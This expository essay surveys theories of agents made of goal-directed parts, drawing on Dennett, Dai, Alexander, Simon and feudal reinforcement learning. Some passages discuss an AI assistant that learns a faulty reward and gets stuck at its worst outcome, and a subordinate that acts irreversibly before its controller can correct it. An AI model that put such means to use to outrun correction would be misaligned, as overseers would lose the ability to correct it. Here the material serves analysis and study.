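# Agents made of parts with their own goals: delegation, control and divergence

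## What it means for an agent to have parts with their own goals

Hierarchical agency describes cases where one agent consists of others. A company, for example, is an agent made up of employees who are also agents. Some psychologists and economists describe a single mind similarly, as a set of processes that share a body but sometimes have different goals. In many of these cases, one part delegates work to the others and tries to control how they do it. Much of the theory concerns whether the parts do the work as intended, and why or why not.

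In *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*, the forum writer plex gives the example of an agent that wants caffeine, decides to get it from coffee, and starts a subprocess to acquire the coffee. The coffee machine is broken, so the process that wanted caffeine decides on tea instead. That should end the search for coffee, but if the subprocess is itself an agent, it still aims to get coffee. It may keep pressing for a walk to the coffee shop, or start to interfere with the process that is now making tea.

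An *agent*, as plex uses the word, is a system that models possible futures and chooses its actions based on their predicted results. A *goal* is a state of affairs that the agent steers towards. The caffeine process is the *controller*, the higher-level process that delegates work and tries to steer the parts that do it. Economists call it the principal. The coffee process is a *subordinate*, a part that carries out delegated work and chooses its actions according to its own goals. Economists call this part the agent, which would be confusing here because the controller and the whole are agents too. The controller and its subordinates together make up *the whole*. Some authors call the whole a "superagent" and the parts "subagents".

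The *delegated goal* is the aim the controller gives to the subordinate, here "get coffee". *Divergence* occurs when subordinates' own goals lead them to bring about something other than what the controller wants. If the subordinate had looked for coffee and found none, that would have been bad luck rather than divergence. The coffee process diverges because it keeps pursuing exactly the goal it was given after the controller's wishes have changed. A subordinate can also diverge in the more familiar way, by pursuing a different goal from the one it was given, as when someone sent on an errand lingers in the shop because the pastries are good.

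A *utility function* puts goals into numbers. It assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for the outcomes the agent prefers. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, uses one to describe an ideal decision-maker, which picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ U(*o*) × P(*o* | *a*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, where U(*o*) is the utility of an outcome and P(*o* | *a*) is its probability if the agent takes action *a*. In Yudkowsky's example, a person's sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death has utility 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. Giving her penicillin therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3, so the person gives it to her.

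Some made-up numbers show how the same rule can lead the two parts of the caffeine agent to different choices. Suppose the controller assigns 1 to any outcome with caffeine and 0 to the rest, while the subordinate assigns 1 only to outcomes with coffee. Making tea in the kitchen has a 0.98 chance of working, and going to the coffee shop has a 0.9 chance, since it may be shut. The controller values tea at 0.98 and the shop at 0.9, so it chooses tea. The subordinate values tea at 0 and the shop at 0.9, so it prefers the shop. Both have calculated correctly from the same facts, so better information would not make the subordinate prefer tea.

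### Means and ends

The controller in this story wants coffee only because it wants caffeine, so getting coffee is an *instrumental* goal, one held for the sake of something else. A *terminal* goal is held for its own sake. The same goal can be both. The University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values* gives the example of owning a dog, which a person may want both for its own sake and for companionship.

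Yudkowsky describes someone who wants chocolate, and therefore wants to drive to the supermarket, and therefore wants to get into the car, and therefore wants the car keys. When this person hears that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, they take the keys back out of their pocket. In his simple model, instrumental values such as wanting the keys are not part of the utility function. They follow from probabilities, meaning beliefs about what leads to what, and change as soon as those beliefs change. They also have unstated limits, so a person who wants to get into a car in order to drive it does not tear the door off with a steam shovel.

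An undivided planner, then, drops a means once it stops leading anywhere. Delegation can take this away. A step in the controller's plan becomes the subordinate's whole purpose, while the reason for the step stays behind with the controller. (plex would go further and replace the instrumental-terminal distinction with one between closely managed and unmanaged parts.)

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that treating a means as an end can be as bad as possible, even if it is usually a good means. They are concerned with an AI assistant that learns what a person likes by watching what she chooses. Suppose Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that cannot tell which is true will serve her badly, because in the second case it should be looking for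 healthier ice cream.

Their formal example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives a reward of 0 per time step. If it tries to leave, it succeeds at each step only with a small probability ε, and then arrives at the instrumental state, where the reward is −1 per step. It can stay there indefinitely or move to the terminal state, which gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward, which requires the agent to keep cycling through the three states.

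Now suppose the assistant's reward function is right except that it assigns the instrumental state a reward of M/20, because people are usually pleased to get there. If, for example, M = 100 and ε = 1/1,000, a full round takes about 1,002 steps and earns 105 by this faulty measure, or roughly 0.1 per step, while sitting still in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the faulty measure will therefore sit still forever. By the person's own measure, it then earns −1 per step, the worst average the environment allows.

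Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version. They write the faulty reward, up to shifting and rescaling, as (1 − β)*r* + β*V*, where *r* is the true reward and *V* measures how much future reward a state leads to under the best policy. For any fixed β above zero, the agent ends up with −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. The theorem covers only this three-state world. They expect similar trouble wherever a rewarding state is hard to revisit and an unrewarding stepping stone to it is easy to revisit, but leave the general result to later work. The coffee process loosely fits this pattern, since it assigns value to the stepping stone and has no term for what lies beyond it.

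### When a collection counts as an agent

All of this assumes that we can tell which things have goals. The most widely used way to tell comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers* (1981), he starts from the ways people predict what a thing will do.

The *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The *design stance* ignores the material and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what it will do when filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. It works out what the agent ought to believe given its situation and what it ought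 to want given its purpose, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, one might predict that a chess computer will not take a knight because it can see that doing so would lose its rook. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the full sense of the word.

Dennett considers the objection that this criterion seems too generous, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. One could say that the lectern wants above all to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. He replies that this description adds no predictive power, because everybody already knew what the lectern would do and fitted the beliefs and desires to it afterwards. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance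 often yields predictions that nobody could practically get in any other way.

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. Martians with unlimited skill in physics could predict every movement on Wall Street from the particles alone, without needing beliefs and desires, which suggests that whether stockbrokers have any might depend on the observer. Dennett thinks it does not. There are countless ways of moving one's fingers and vocal cords to order 500 shares, and the market responds to all of them alike. Martians who saw only particles would miss this real pattern. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is an objective fact.

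Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, carries the test over to collections. Kulveit is an AI safety researcher who wants a mathematical theory of agents made of agents, and the piece is a dialogue in which he explains the idea to the AI model Claude. A collection counts as a higher-level agent when it is useful to model it as one. Claude suggests how some cases come out, and Kulveit agrees with the reasoning:

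- A corporation passes. Its goals, its strategies and its beliefs about the market are often the best guide to what it will do.
- An ant colony probably passes. Treating it as something that tries to survive, grow and protect its queen may predict more than tracking how single ants interact.
- A crowd in a shopping centre fails. One does better to think about individual people and the physics of crowds.

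These judgements are sensible, but nobody in the dialogue tested them by comparing a forecast based on a company's supposed aims with one based on knowledge of its staff. Kulveit also concedes that he does not yet have a satisfactory account of what makes a collection a real superagent, and he offers the intentional stance as a practical test in the meantime. For a hierarchy, he also requires that it be useful to see agents on at least two levels. The corporation easily meets this condition, since its employees plainly have goals. The colony is a less clear case because, although Dennett counts insects among the creatures on which the stance works, there is much less to attribute to one ant than to one employee.

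### Subroutines, subordinates and equals

A collection can pass Kulveit's test without a controller. In an ant colony, for example, no ant assigns the work, and the queen's role is to lay eggs. One source of confusion in the literature, which a commenter on plex's post complained about, is that people use "subagent" both for the members of a group that acts as one and for a process to which something else has delegated a task.

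A plain subroutine is neither of these. Suppose the caffeine process had merely triggered a fixed script that walks to the machine and presses the button. If the machine were broken, the script would press the button, nothing would happen, and the script would end, as the design stance predicts. The script would never set off for the coffee shop, because it has no representation of coffee to guide it. A subordinate with a goal finds another route when the first is blocked, which ordinarily makes it more useful than the script but is also why the controller may have trouble stopping it.

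Two flatmates who share a kitchen may get in each other's way as they pursue their own goals, but this is conflict rather than divergence, because they are equals and neither gave the other a goal to depart from. Another commenter gave markets, democracies and networks as examples of organisation that is not top-down. plex replied that in these cases too, a superagent manages the parts or selects them for trust. That seems a stretch for a market, where the law may limit what traders do but nothing assigns them their goals.

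Some readers doubted that the coffee story describes a human brain. One, who reported a couple of decades of work in computational cognitive neuroscience, argued that planning needs most of the higher brain areas at once, so a person can pursue only one line of strategic thought at a time. On this view, a person is a single agent that switches between goals. The goals compete for attention, but there are no separate planners working against each other. Others, including plex, held that much purposeful processing happens in parallel, and the thread did not settle the question. If the sceptics are right, the story still illustrates delegation, but organisations and software are the places to look for its clearest instances.

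A higher-level agent can be weaker than its parts. Kulveit gives the example of a Tea Appreciation Society at a university. One can describe the society as a whole with its members as parts, and it has some agency, since it books rooms and buys tea, but each member is a far more capable agent. A controller may likewise be weaker than the subordinate it is trying to steer.

### Wanting something done and wanting to be right

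A controller's goals can differ in kind from its subordinates' goals. A *behavioural goal* is to have certain things happen or to have somebody do them. A *predictive goal* is to have accurate forecasts or beliefs.

A scene in Dennett's essay includes both behavioural and predictive goals, though he uses it for another purpose. Mrs Gardner answers a phone call from someone who is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. Two observers, one from Earth and one from Mars, listen in and compete to predict what will happen next. Mrs Gardner's goal is behavioural, because she wants the wine to arrive, while the observers' goal is to predict correctly. If every shop is shut, she will be disappointed, but an observer who predicted it will be delighted.

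The same subordinate can help with one of the two kinds of goal and hinder the other. A process that never gives up on getting coffee hinders a controller that wants caffeine from any available source. But it helps a controller that only needs to predict where the agent will be in ten minutes, because the agent will always be at the coffee shop.

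## A controller that can reward and rewrite its subordinate but cannot act

Unlike the controller in the coffee story, which can make the tea itself, some controllers can act only through a subordinate. *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (Wei Dai, 2009) describes a toy agent with such a controller. Dai, a computer engineer who posts on the forum LessWrong, meant it as a test for methods of putting human preferences into a well-defined and rational form. Before trying a method on people, its proponents could work out what it would produce for an agent with only two parts. Dai also thought the model shed some light on real people, although it leaves out a good deal, and he took much of its picture of the mind from the economist Robin Hanson.

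The controller stands for the unconscious parts of a mind and wants health, sex, status and power. The subordinate stands for the conscious parts. It alone decides what the agent does, and it wants pleasure, freedom from pain, and whatever else the controller has made it want. The controller can influence the subordinate's decisions in two ways. It can give the subordinate pleasure or pain, for example by rewarding it for finding something tasty to eat. It can also change the subordinate's terminal values directly, for example by making it obsessed with number theory to gain status as a mathematician.

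The subordinate normally knows nothing about this. Pleasures and pains seem to follow certain events, and it learns to expect them. Its interests change now and then for no reason it can see. One day the number theorist suddenly becomes convinced that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and goes into politics and philanthropy, unaware that the controller has found a better route to power.

Dai writes no equations, but the arrangement fits the notation for expected utility. Let R(*o*) be the pleasure minus the pain that follows an outcome *o*, and let V(*o*) be the value that the subordinate's current interests give to *o*. The subordinate picks the action *a* with the highest

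Σ [R(*o*) + V(*o*)] × P(*o* | *a*)

The controller has its own utility function U, which depends only on health, sex, status and power. It sets R and V so that the action *a* the subordinate likes best scores as high as possible on U, but it never picks *a* itself.

V can be entirely different from U without the two parts diverging, as long as the subordinate's actions happen to suit the controller. For example, a mathematician who cares only about prime numbers may still become famous, which gives the controller its status even though the subordinate never sought any.

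### What the model explains

Dai lists four features of human preference that such an agent would share. The first is an aversion to *wireheading*, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. The subordinate wants pleasure, so it should welcome wireheading, but it recoils and cannot fully explain why. A wirehead has little chance of sex, status or power, so the controller has given the subordinate a terminal value against becoming one. The controller also has a motive that Dai does not mention. A subordinate that gets all its pleasure from an electrode no longer needs the controller's rewards, so the controller loses one of its two means of control.

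The agent will also sincerely deny that it seeks status. The subordinate does the talking and doesn't know the controller's aims, so when it says it loves mathematics for its own sake, it is telling the truth about itself.

Power corrupts this agent for much the same reason. While it is still gaining power, it can honestly say that it wants power only to help people, because the controller has given it altruistic values that help it rise. Once its power is secure, it no longer needs those values to rise, and they often disappear.

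Finally, the model would explain why people devote themselves to interests as different as abstract art, sports, model trains and astronomy, and why they sometimes drop one for another without apparent reason. Both make sense if interests are tools that the controller picks to suit the circumstances. In a later comment, Dai wrote that he had come to feel more empathy with people, such as Bertrand Russell, who largely gave up their former interests for political or social causes late in life.

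These explanations are open to Dennett's complaint about the lectern, because Dai fitted the controller's aims to facts that everyone already knew. The fourth explanation is also doubtful for a separate reason. One commenter on Dai's post thought a status-seeking controller was unlikely to choose mathematics, since too few people gain status from it to justify all the talent that goes into it. He suggested that people instead tend to become obsessed with whatever their society encourages, whether digging or hunting whales, because the skills people needed to survive varied so much from place to place. On that account, a passion for number theory is a misfiring of this tendency, and no part of the mind chose it.

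### How far the subordinate can stray

The values a controller gives its subordinate may stop serving the controller when circumstances change. Suppose that this happens *n* times a year, that the controller takes *T* months to notice and install better values, and that it loses *c* points of utility per month in the meantime. Its average loss is *n* × *c* × *T* points a year. With two changes a year, a loss of 5 points a month and a delay of three months, the controller loses 30 points a year. Cutting the delay to one month would reduce the loss to 10. The loss shrinks in proportion to the delay, however much the subordinate's goals differ from the controller's.

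This calculation assumes that rewriting the subordinate stops the loss. Dai gives a case where it does not. A subordinate with altruistic values writes an AI program that shares them and runs it before the controller can delete the altruism. The controller can delete the altruism the next day, but the program is already running and does not depend on what the subordinate now wants.

Whether such a rebellion succeeds depends on whether the subordinate can finish before the controller corrects it. If an irreversible act takes a time *D* from its first visible step to its last, the controller can prevent it only by correcting the subordinate in a time *T* shorter than *D*. A political career takes decades, so the controller has plenty of time to revise the politician's values. Writing the AI program may also take years, but the controller can use that time only if it understands what the program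 is for. If it notices nothing until the subordinate reaches for the button, it has about a second to intervene.

Divergence stays limited when the controller notices and corrects it before the subordinate can do something permanent. Pleasure and pain do little to prevent a single irreversible act, because the subordinate learns to anticipate them from experience, and the pain would come only after the act. The controller would have to instill an aversion beforehand, as it did with wireheading, which may be just as hard to undo.

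The subordinate's ignorance also protects the controller, because a subordinate that knew its values would be rewritten again might want to act first. A commenter asked what would happen if someone told the subordinate about the controller and asked it what should be done. Dai replied that he did not know and that this was one of the questions he was asking.

Hanson, who joined the discussion, found it hard to imagine the conscious part taking over completely without a redesign of the whole mind, since neither part can function without the other. That is a fair point about a subordinate that wants to be rid of its controller, but the altruist with the AI program only needs to get one thing done in the outside world, even if the controller then changes the altruist's values.

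### Whose preferences count

Dai considers whether somebody who wanted to help this agent should serve the preferences of the agent as a whole, those of the subordinate, or some compromise between the two parts.

If we consider the agent as a whole, the controller's goals seem to be the terminal ones, and the subordinate's love of number theory seems to be a means to status. Any mind contains many subroutines with their own subgoals, and a subgoal would look like a terminal value to someone who examined its subroutine in isolation. Nobody thinks such subgoals are part of what the mind really wants, and it is not obvious why the subordinate should be an exception.

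The obvious reply is that the subordinate is conscious and the controller is not, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. Dai cites the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who defended this position earlier the same year in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009). Alexander was writing about *akrasia*, or weakness of will, in which people fail to do what they believe they want to do. The economist Bryan Caplan had argued that much talk of self-control problems is for show. In his view, a man who loses his family through drinking may simply prefer to drink, but he gets more sympathy if he calls himself a fool. Alexander objected that he sincerely wanted to study instead of browsing the internet, and that he had tried anti-procrastination methods without telling anyone.

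Alexander then noticed that in both theories, the conscious mind determines what a person says and the unconscious mind determines what the person does. The theories differ only in which mind's preferences they call real. Economists understandably care about the preferences that show up in purchases. Alexander sides with the conscious mind because it can reason, is informed by morality, and has experiences, and he sees no reason to care what the unconscious thinks.

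This argument depends on the claim that the controller feels nothing, and Dai allowed in the comments that it might be conscious but unable to speak. Billon, in *Have we vindicated the motivational unconscious yet?*, gives that possibility some support. He concludes that the motives people call unconscious must be ones they feel, even though they have little or no access to them in thought. If so, consciousness would not separate the two parts clearly enough to settle which of them counts.

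Dai's worry about serving only the subordinate is that its preferences are neither stable nor consistent. The agent would say it wanted number theory one year and philanthropy another, and this randomness seemed wrong to him. A commenter wondered why, since people often keep wanting something for its own sake, most clearly in romantic love, even after reflecting that they came to want it partly by chance.

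Growing up complicates the problem. One reader argued that protecting the subordinate's values in a ten-year-old boy would have left him forever wanting sweets and video games and avoiding girls. Another answered that this would have been good for the boy. The second reader was glad to have changed, but said the change was a disaster, "tantamount to death", from his younger self's point of view.

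Dai thought Hanson favoured a compromise and admitted he did not really understand the rationale. In Hanson's explanation, the controller adjusts the subordinate slowly and imprecisely, while the subordinate suffers because it cannot foresee how its values will change. Both would gain if the subordinate held values closer to the controller's, which would need less frequent adjustment. The subordinate could even keep its illusion of being in charge, which matters to it and does the controller no harm. However, the gap between the two sets of values is often useful, because a person who sincerely professes noble aims attracts friends. A more honest agent might therefore have fewer allies, though it would have less inner conflict.

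This gives both parts a reason to get along while they are stuck with each other. When Dai asked whether the subordinate would still owe the controller anything if it could take over completely, Hanson declined to give a firm opinion. A subordinate that no longer needs the controller has no obvious reason to keep a compromise based on mutual advantage.

Other readers doubted that there was anything to extract. One argued that a physical description of a brain contains no preferences, so any list of what the agent wants is somebody's interpretation. Dai suggested that one could, in principle, check every possible way of building a machine with a given utility function, including flawed ways, to see which matches the brain. But several utility functions might match the same brain, each with different flaws, so one would also need a theory of which match is the most flawed. Without that theory,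 the mathematician could be pursuing theorems well or pursuing status badly.

### Alexander's version: a subordinate that speaks

Dai left akrasia out of his model, and it is hard to see how he could have included it. If the conscious part decides what the agent does, the agent should not browse the internet when that part wants to study. Alexander (2010), in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, changes the model to allow for akrasia by giving the unconscious part control of action and making the conscious part something like a public relations office.

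The unconscious part wants sex, status and survival. It could claim to want more admirable things, but most people lie badly and others would notice. So the mind separates off a small part, convinces it that its goals are all admirable, and lets it speak. When somebody asks what the person values, the conscious part says "compassion", and nobody detects a lie because that part believes its answer. The controller has delegated only speech, and the subordinate is useful because it does not share the controller's goals.

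If the conscious part only talked, a person's words would have no bearing on their actions. Other people would soon learn not to trust their promises. After the person had repeatedly vowed eternal love and left the next morning, the conscious part would also notice that it was not in charge, and it could no longer make the vow with full conviction. The controller therefore has to act on the admirable goals some of the time.

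How often the controller pays depends on the cost. Alexander's example is a man in love with a woman who would be impressed by somebody who cares about the rainforest. Whether he donates depends on how much he wants to win her, how much the donation would strengthen her belief that he cares, and what it costs. The controller pays if *B* × Δ*p* is greater than *X*, where *B* is the value of being believed, Δ*p* is the increase in the probability of being believed, and *X* is the cost. If being believed is worth $200 to him and a donation would raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.6, he will give up to $20.

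The controller must also convince the conscious part, which would become suspicious if the man gave money only when his date was watching. So the controller also gets him to give a little when a stranger asks, which Alexander calls *self-signalling*. On this account, akrasia is the controller's refusal to do more for the subordinate's goals than it must to keep everyone convinced, including the subordinate. Alexander thinks at least two other kinds of akrasia exist, one that comes from overvaluing the near future and one from the way the brain works.

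The second audience helps Alexander explain an odd piece of behaviour. He once crossed the street to avoid a beggar, which made no sense to him afterwards, since either he wanted to give the man money or he did not. Made-up penalties show how crossing could be the best choice for the controller. Giving loses 1 point, and refusing loses 3 because it weakens the conscious part's belief in its own compassion. Crossing the street loses almost nothing, as long as the conscious part does not think about why it happened. Once Alexander did think about it, he expected to stop crossing the street to avoid beggars. Two readers suggested more simply that some people find beggars unpleasant to be near, and that some dislike awkward encounters and avoid them just as they avoid telemarketers' calls.

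A subordinate that reasons too well can therefore harm the controller. If the conscious part works out that caring about the rainforest means cycling to work, the controller must either accept the effort of cycling or lose some of its reputation. Alexander concludes that the controller gains by impairing the conscious part's reasoning, though not so badly that it loses its skill with language. He suggests that the unconscious presents its actions to the conscious part as the conscious part's own idea, and that the conscious part then makes up reasons for them. For example, a buyer who feels drawn to the green car will find arguments for green. He adds that when researchers cause a movement by stimulating the brain with magnetic pulses, the person may come up with a plausible reason for it.

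### Objections to the two-part mind

Several readers thought Dai had misidentified the controller. They said the part that wants status and reproduction is evolution, and the brain is its subordinate. Yudkowsky similarly found people easier to understand as subordinates whose controller is dead. Pleasure and pain still steer them, but these are leftovers from natural selection that make surprisingly little sense outside the environment in which humans evolved. Such a controller does not plan, so it cannot plan against someone who resists it.

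The difference matters for divergence because natural selection works over generations and cannot revise one person's interests in middle age. If it were the controller, the time *T* would be longer than a life and nothing would hold the individual back. When one reader offered Isaac Newton as proof that mathematics brings status, another pointed out that Newton never had children. Dai replied that he had meant the unconscious parts of a mind. If no controller exists there, he asked, what hands out pleasure and pain and changes people's interests in such an apparently purposeful way? His question assumes that the changes do serve a purpose. The evidence in the discussion was anecdotal, such as a reader who had stopped enjoying computer games and thought this was because his controller had discovered that they brought no real status.

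Pain is a separate problem for the model. Someone being tortured gains nothing from pain they cannot stop, and would often do better to stay calm. If the unconscious could withhold pain whenever that served its ends, torture would not hurt. A defender of the model could reply that the rules for pain are fixed and that the unconscious can adjust only the subordinate's interests. That seems right, but it means the unconscious can adjust only one of its two means of control, and the other sometimes works against it.

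Other critics objected to treating the parts as agents. One commenter said Dai had merely replaced one little person in the head with two, and that the conscious part is more like a computer's graphics chip, which produces pictures for others to see and gets credit for the work of the rest of the machine. Another replied that Dai was asking a moral question about a simplified agent, not modelling a human being. That reply defends the question of whose preferences count, but not the four explanations of human behaviour.

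Alexander could not use the same defence, because he was trying to model people. JanetK, a reader of his post, said that she had one mind, which was aware of some of its activity and unaware of the rest. She experienced akrasia too, but took it to show only that she was sometimes conflicted. Another reader, torekp, said that the distinction between conscious and unconscious was unobjectionable, but that it was a mistake to give the unconscious the coherence and the skill at pursuing goals that we associate with conscious thought. Alexander replied that unconscious processing clearly takes place and needs an explanation. He agreed that his theory was crazy, but said it was no "crazier than necessary to explain the crazy data". Neither reader had denied unconscious processing, however, and a mind can do a great deal outside awareness without containing a second planner. Kaj Sotala's *Subagents,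 akrasia, and coherence in humans*, a later treatment of the same problem, keeps the idea of parts with different goals but has many parts and no straightforward hierarchy.

The walled-off part also seems to know more than it should. One reader told Alexander that anyone reasonably good at introspection finds many conflicting goals, not just admirable ones. Alexander replied that he honestly believed he wanted to help others. The reader asked whether he didn't also believe he wanted sex and status, since he had just written an article about it.

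Another commenter, Psychohistorian, objected that the model can fit anything, and compared it to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers once added to planetary orbits to save a wrong theory. He thought it would have been much easier for evolution to make people better liars than to make them conscious. BenP added that without a plausible story of how the two parts evolved, an author can give them whatever motives fit the data. Alexander answered that people who could not signal would have failed, and that people who signalled but never followed through would have convinced nobody. He did not know the genetic details, but said biologists lack those for many well-established traits. He would welcome a more elegant model, but knew of no other that explained mental conflict without skipping the difficult parts.

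Alexander's argument is stronger against BenP than against Psychohistorian. The pressures he describes would favour people who mostly believe what they say and partly live up to it, but a single muddled mind could fit that description as well as two separate parts could. He also concedes two large gaps. He cannot predict when the conscious part will openly criticise the unconscious one, as when somebody calls their own fear of flying stupid. He also cannot explain how the unconscious comes to fear a man on a plane with a countdown timer, since recognising the danger takes language and conscious thought. A commenter called pjeby suggested that the conscious part imagines the explosion and the unconscious responds to the imagined scene as it would to a real one.

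One reader, cousin_it, proposed a test of the theory. If the controller works only as hard as it must to keep up appearances, people should show less akrasia when they can impress others only by reaching a goal, and more when being seen to try is enough. He was not sure that this held in his own life. Alexander said that he was partly inspired by a complaint about an AI research institute, where many people volunteered to help but few did anything once they had a project. *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality* (2010) describes a private version, in which people go through the motions of studying, feel good about their diligence and pay little attention to whether they have learned anything. Both examples fit the prediction, but ordinary laziness would also explain them, and neither compares the two conditions.

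## Why a controller delegates goals instead of giving instructions

A controller that gave its subordinates scripts instead of goals wouldn't have to restrain them, but somebody would have to write each script in advance. Whoever writes a script like the one in the coffee story has to foresee the broken machine and the locked kitchen, and the number of instructions grows quickly with the number of things that can vary.

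A controller who names a destination doesn't have to give the driver an instruction for every situation along the route. If the route has three junctions, and each may be in any of ten conditions, such as clear, flooded or blocked by a lorry, the first junction needs 10 instructions. If the best turn at each junction also depends on the conditions at earlier ones, the second needs 10 × 10 = 100 and the third needs 1,000, for a total of 1,110. With *k* conditions at each of *n* junctions, the total is *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ, so adding two more junctions to this route would raise it to 111,110.

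The figure of 1,110 is an upper limit. If only the condition of the present junction matters, 30 instructions are enough.

Naming the destination moves the work of choosing turns to the driver, who makes three choices instead of 1,110 because only three conditions come up. The driver can also see the junctions, which the controller cannot. In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett (2024) cites the economist Friedrich Hayek for the same point about economies, where much of the relevant information is scattered among the population and no central planner has it.

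The driver could phone the controller from each of the three junctions, which would reduce the list to three instructions. At five minutes a call, this would add 15 minutes to the trip, and the driver would have no time to call if a child ran into the road. If 100 drivers each made one such trip a day, the controller would also need 25 hours a day to answer the calls.

However, giving a driver only a destination doesn't convey everything the controller wants. The controller may not want to pay for the toll road, and the driver who knows the roads best may also prefer a scenic route. Scripts are still better when there are few conditions and the controller knows them all.

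### Systems that divide into units

The driver's trip is easy to hand over because little else depends on it. If every turn changed the best route for the other 99 drivers, the controller could not deal with one driver at a time. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon argued that most of the complex systems we meet are closer to the easy case. He used the word "hierarchy" for anything made of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, with or without a boss, so a book and an animal's body are both hierarchies.

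Simon calls a system *nearly decomposable* when the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible compared with those inside them. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within a room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is nearly uniform. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the rest of the process.

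Near-decomposability favours layers of control. If a building has ten rooms of ten cubicles each, a controller concerned with the next few days needs 10 readings instead of 100. It can give each room's subordinate a target temperature and ignore the cubicles, and the subordinate can correct a cold corner within hours without checking distant rooms. Simon saw a similar division in organisations, where employees generally interact more within departments than between them, and more senior executives are thought to plan further ahead.

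He also used a parable about two watchmakers to explain why such systems should be common. Tempus and Hora both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger units, so when he answers a call he loses only the unit he was assembling.

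Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch if each added part brings a 1 in 100 chance of interruption. The ratio is actually closer to 2,000, since Tempus must place about 2.3 million parts for every watch he finishes and Hora about 1,170. Simon's figure is too high because he counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although nine in ten succeed and use all ten parts. Either ratio supports his point that systems with stable intermediate forms can evolve in the time available, while others of the same size mostly cannot.

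Hora's units have no goals, so the parable illustrates layers better than delegation. Simon's example of a safe is closer to delegation. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly would try, on average, half of the 100¹⁰ possibilities, or 50 billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs about 10 × 50 = 500 tries. Ten helpers could take one dial each, and none of them would need to know whether the safe had opened.

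Some systems do not divide this neatly. *Complex systems* (2011), a blog post that discusses Simon, cites labour unions and business lobby groups, which matter a great deal in modern democracies but are not part of the state. The same lobby group may influence both a government department's policy and a healthcare system's business strategy. A controller that gave the two bodies separate goals and assumed they were independent would miss this shared influence. *Simon on complexity* (2013) calls Simon's view of social complexity "significantly incomplete", because as late as 1996 he had not adopted ideas from complex adaptive systems theory.

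Simon anticipated part of this criticism. He wrote that formal hierarchy in human organisations exists only on paper, since people have many relations besides the lines of authority. He also admitted that complex systems without a hierarchy might escape our notice because they are too hard for us to understand, which would make hierarchies seem more common than they are.

Layers can also protect a controller from its subordinates' reactions. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) models a large population of lower-level parts reacting to a changing environment. If their combined reaction directly resets the constraints above them, expectations can cycle. Intermediate layers damp the reaction exponentially. For example, if each layer halved it, five layers would reduce it to about 3 per cent. But too many layers delay and weaken the signals, and the system adapts less well. These results come from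 a mathematical model, so they give a reason to expect a best number of layers but do not establish that number for any particular organisation.

### Feudal reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A common method, *Q-learning*, keeps a table of values Q(*s*, *a*), each an estimate of the future reward if the program takes action *a* in state *s*, and corrects these estimates with experience. In a large maze with a reward only at the goal, the program may wander for a long time before it learns anything useful, because it gets no sign along the way that it is getting closer.

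People plan a journey in stages rather than footstep by footstep. In the example from AIhub's *theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024), someone visiting a friend first sets smaller goals, such as putting on shoes and catching the bus, and only then makes the small decisions that achieve them. Dayan and Hinton built a learning program on this idea in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993). They divided a maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on down to single squares. Every area at every level has a manager, which controls the managers below it and is subordinate to the one above.

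A manager can order a move north, south, east or west, or it can order a search for the goal within the present area. The top manager can only order a search, because there is nowhere else to go, and the lowest managers can only order moves. The program then works as follows:

1. The top manager orders a search of the whole maze.
2. The manager below looks at where the agent is and what the order was, and chooses an order of its own, such as "east".
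3. This order becomes part of the next manager's state, so that manager can learn to act differently under "east" than under "search here". The process repeats down to the lowest level, where the agent moves one square.
4. A manager gets control back only when the agent has moved from one area to another at that manager's level. It then rewards its subordinate if the subordinate did what it was told.
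5. Each manager whose area changed updates its estimates, provided that all the levels below it carried out their orders.

The ordinary program's table Q(*s*, *a*) therefore becomes Q(*s*, *c*, *a*), where *c* is the command from above. The command "east" means nothing to the subordinate at first, but it learns the meaning from which actions bring reward while that command is in force.

Dayan and Hinton call their rule for rewarding subordinates *reward hiding*. Suppose a manager orders "east" when the goal is in the west. The subordinate is rewarded if it reaches the eastern area, even though the agent is now further from the goal, and gets nothing if it strays west and happens to find the goal. The designers deliberately gave the subordinate a different goal from the controller's.

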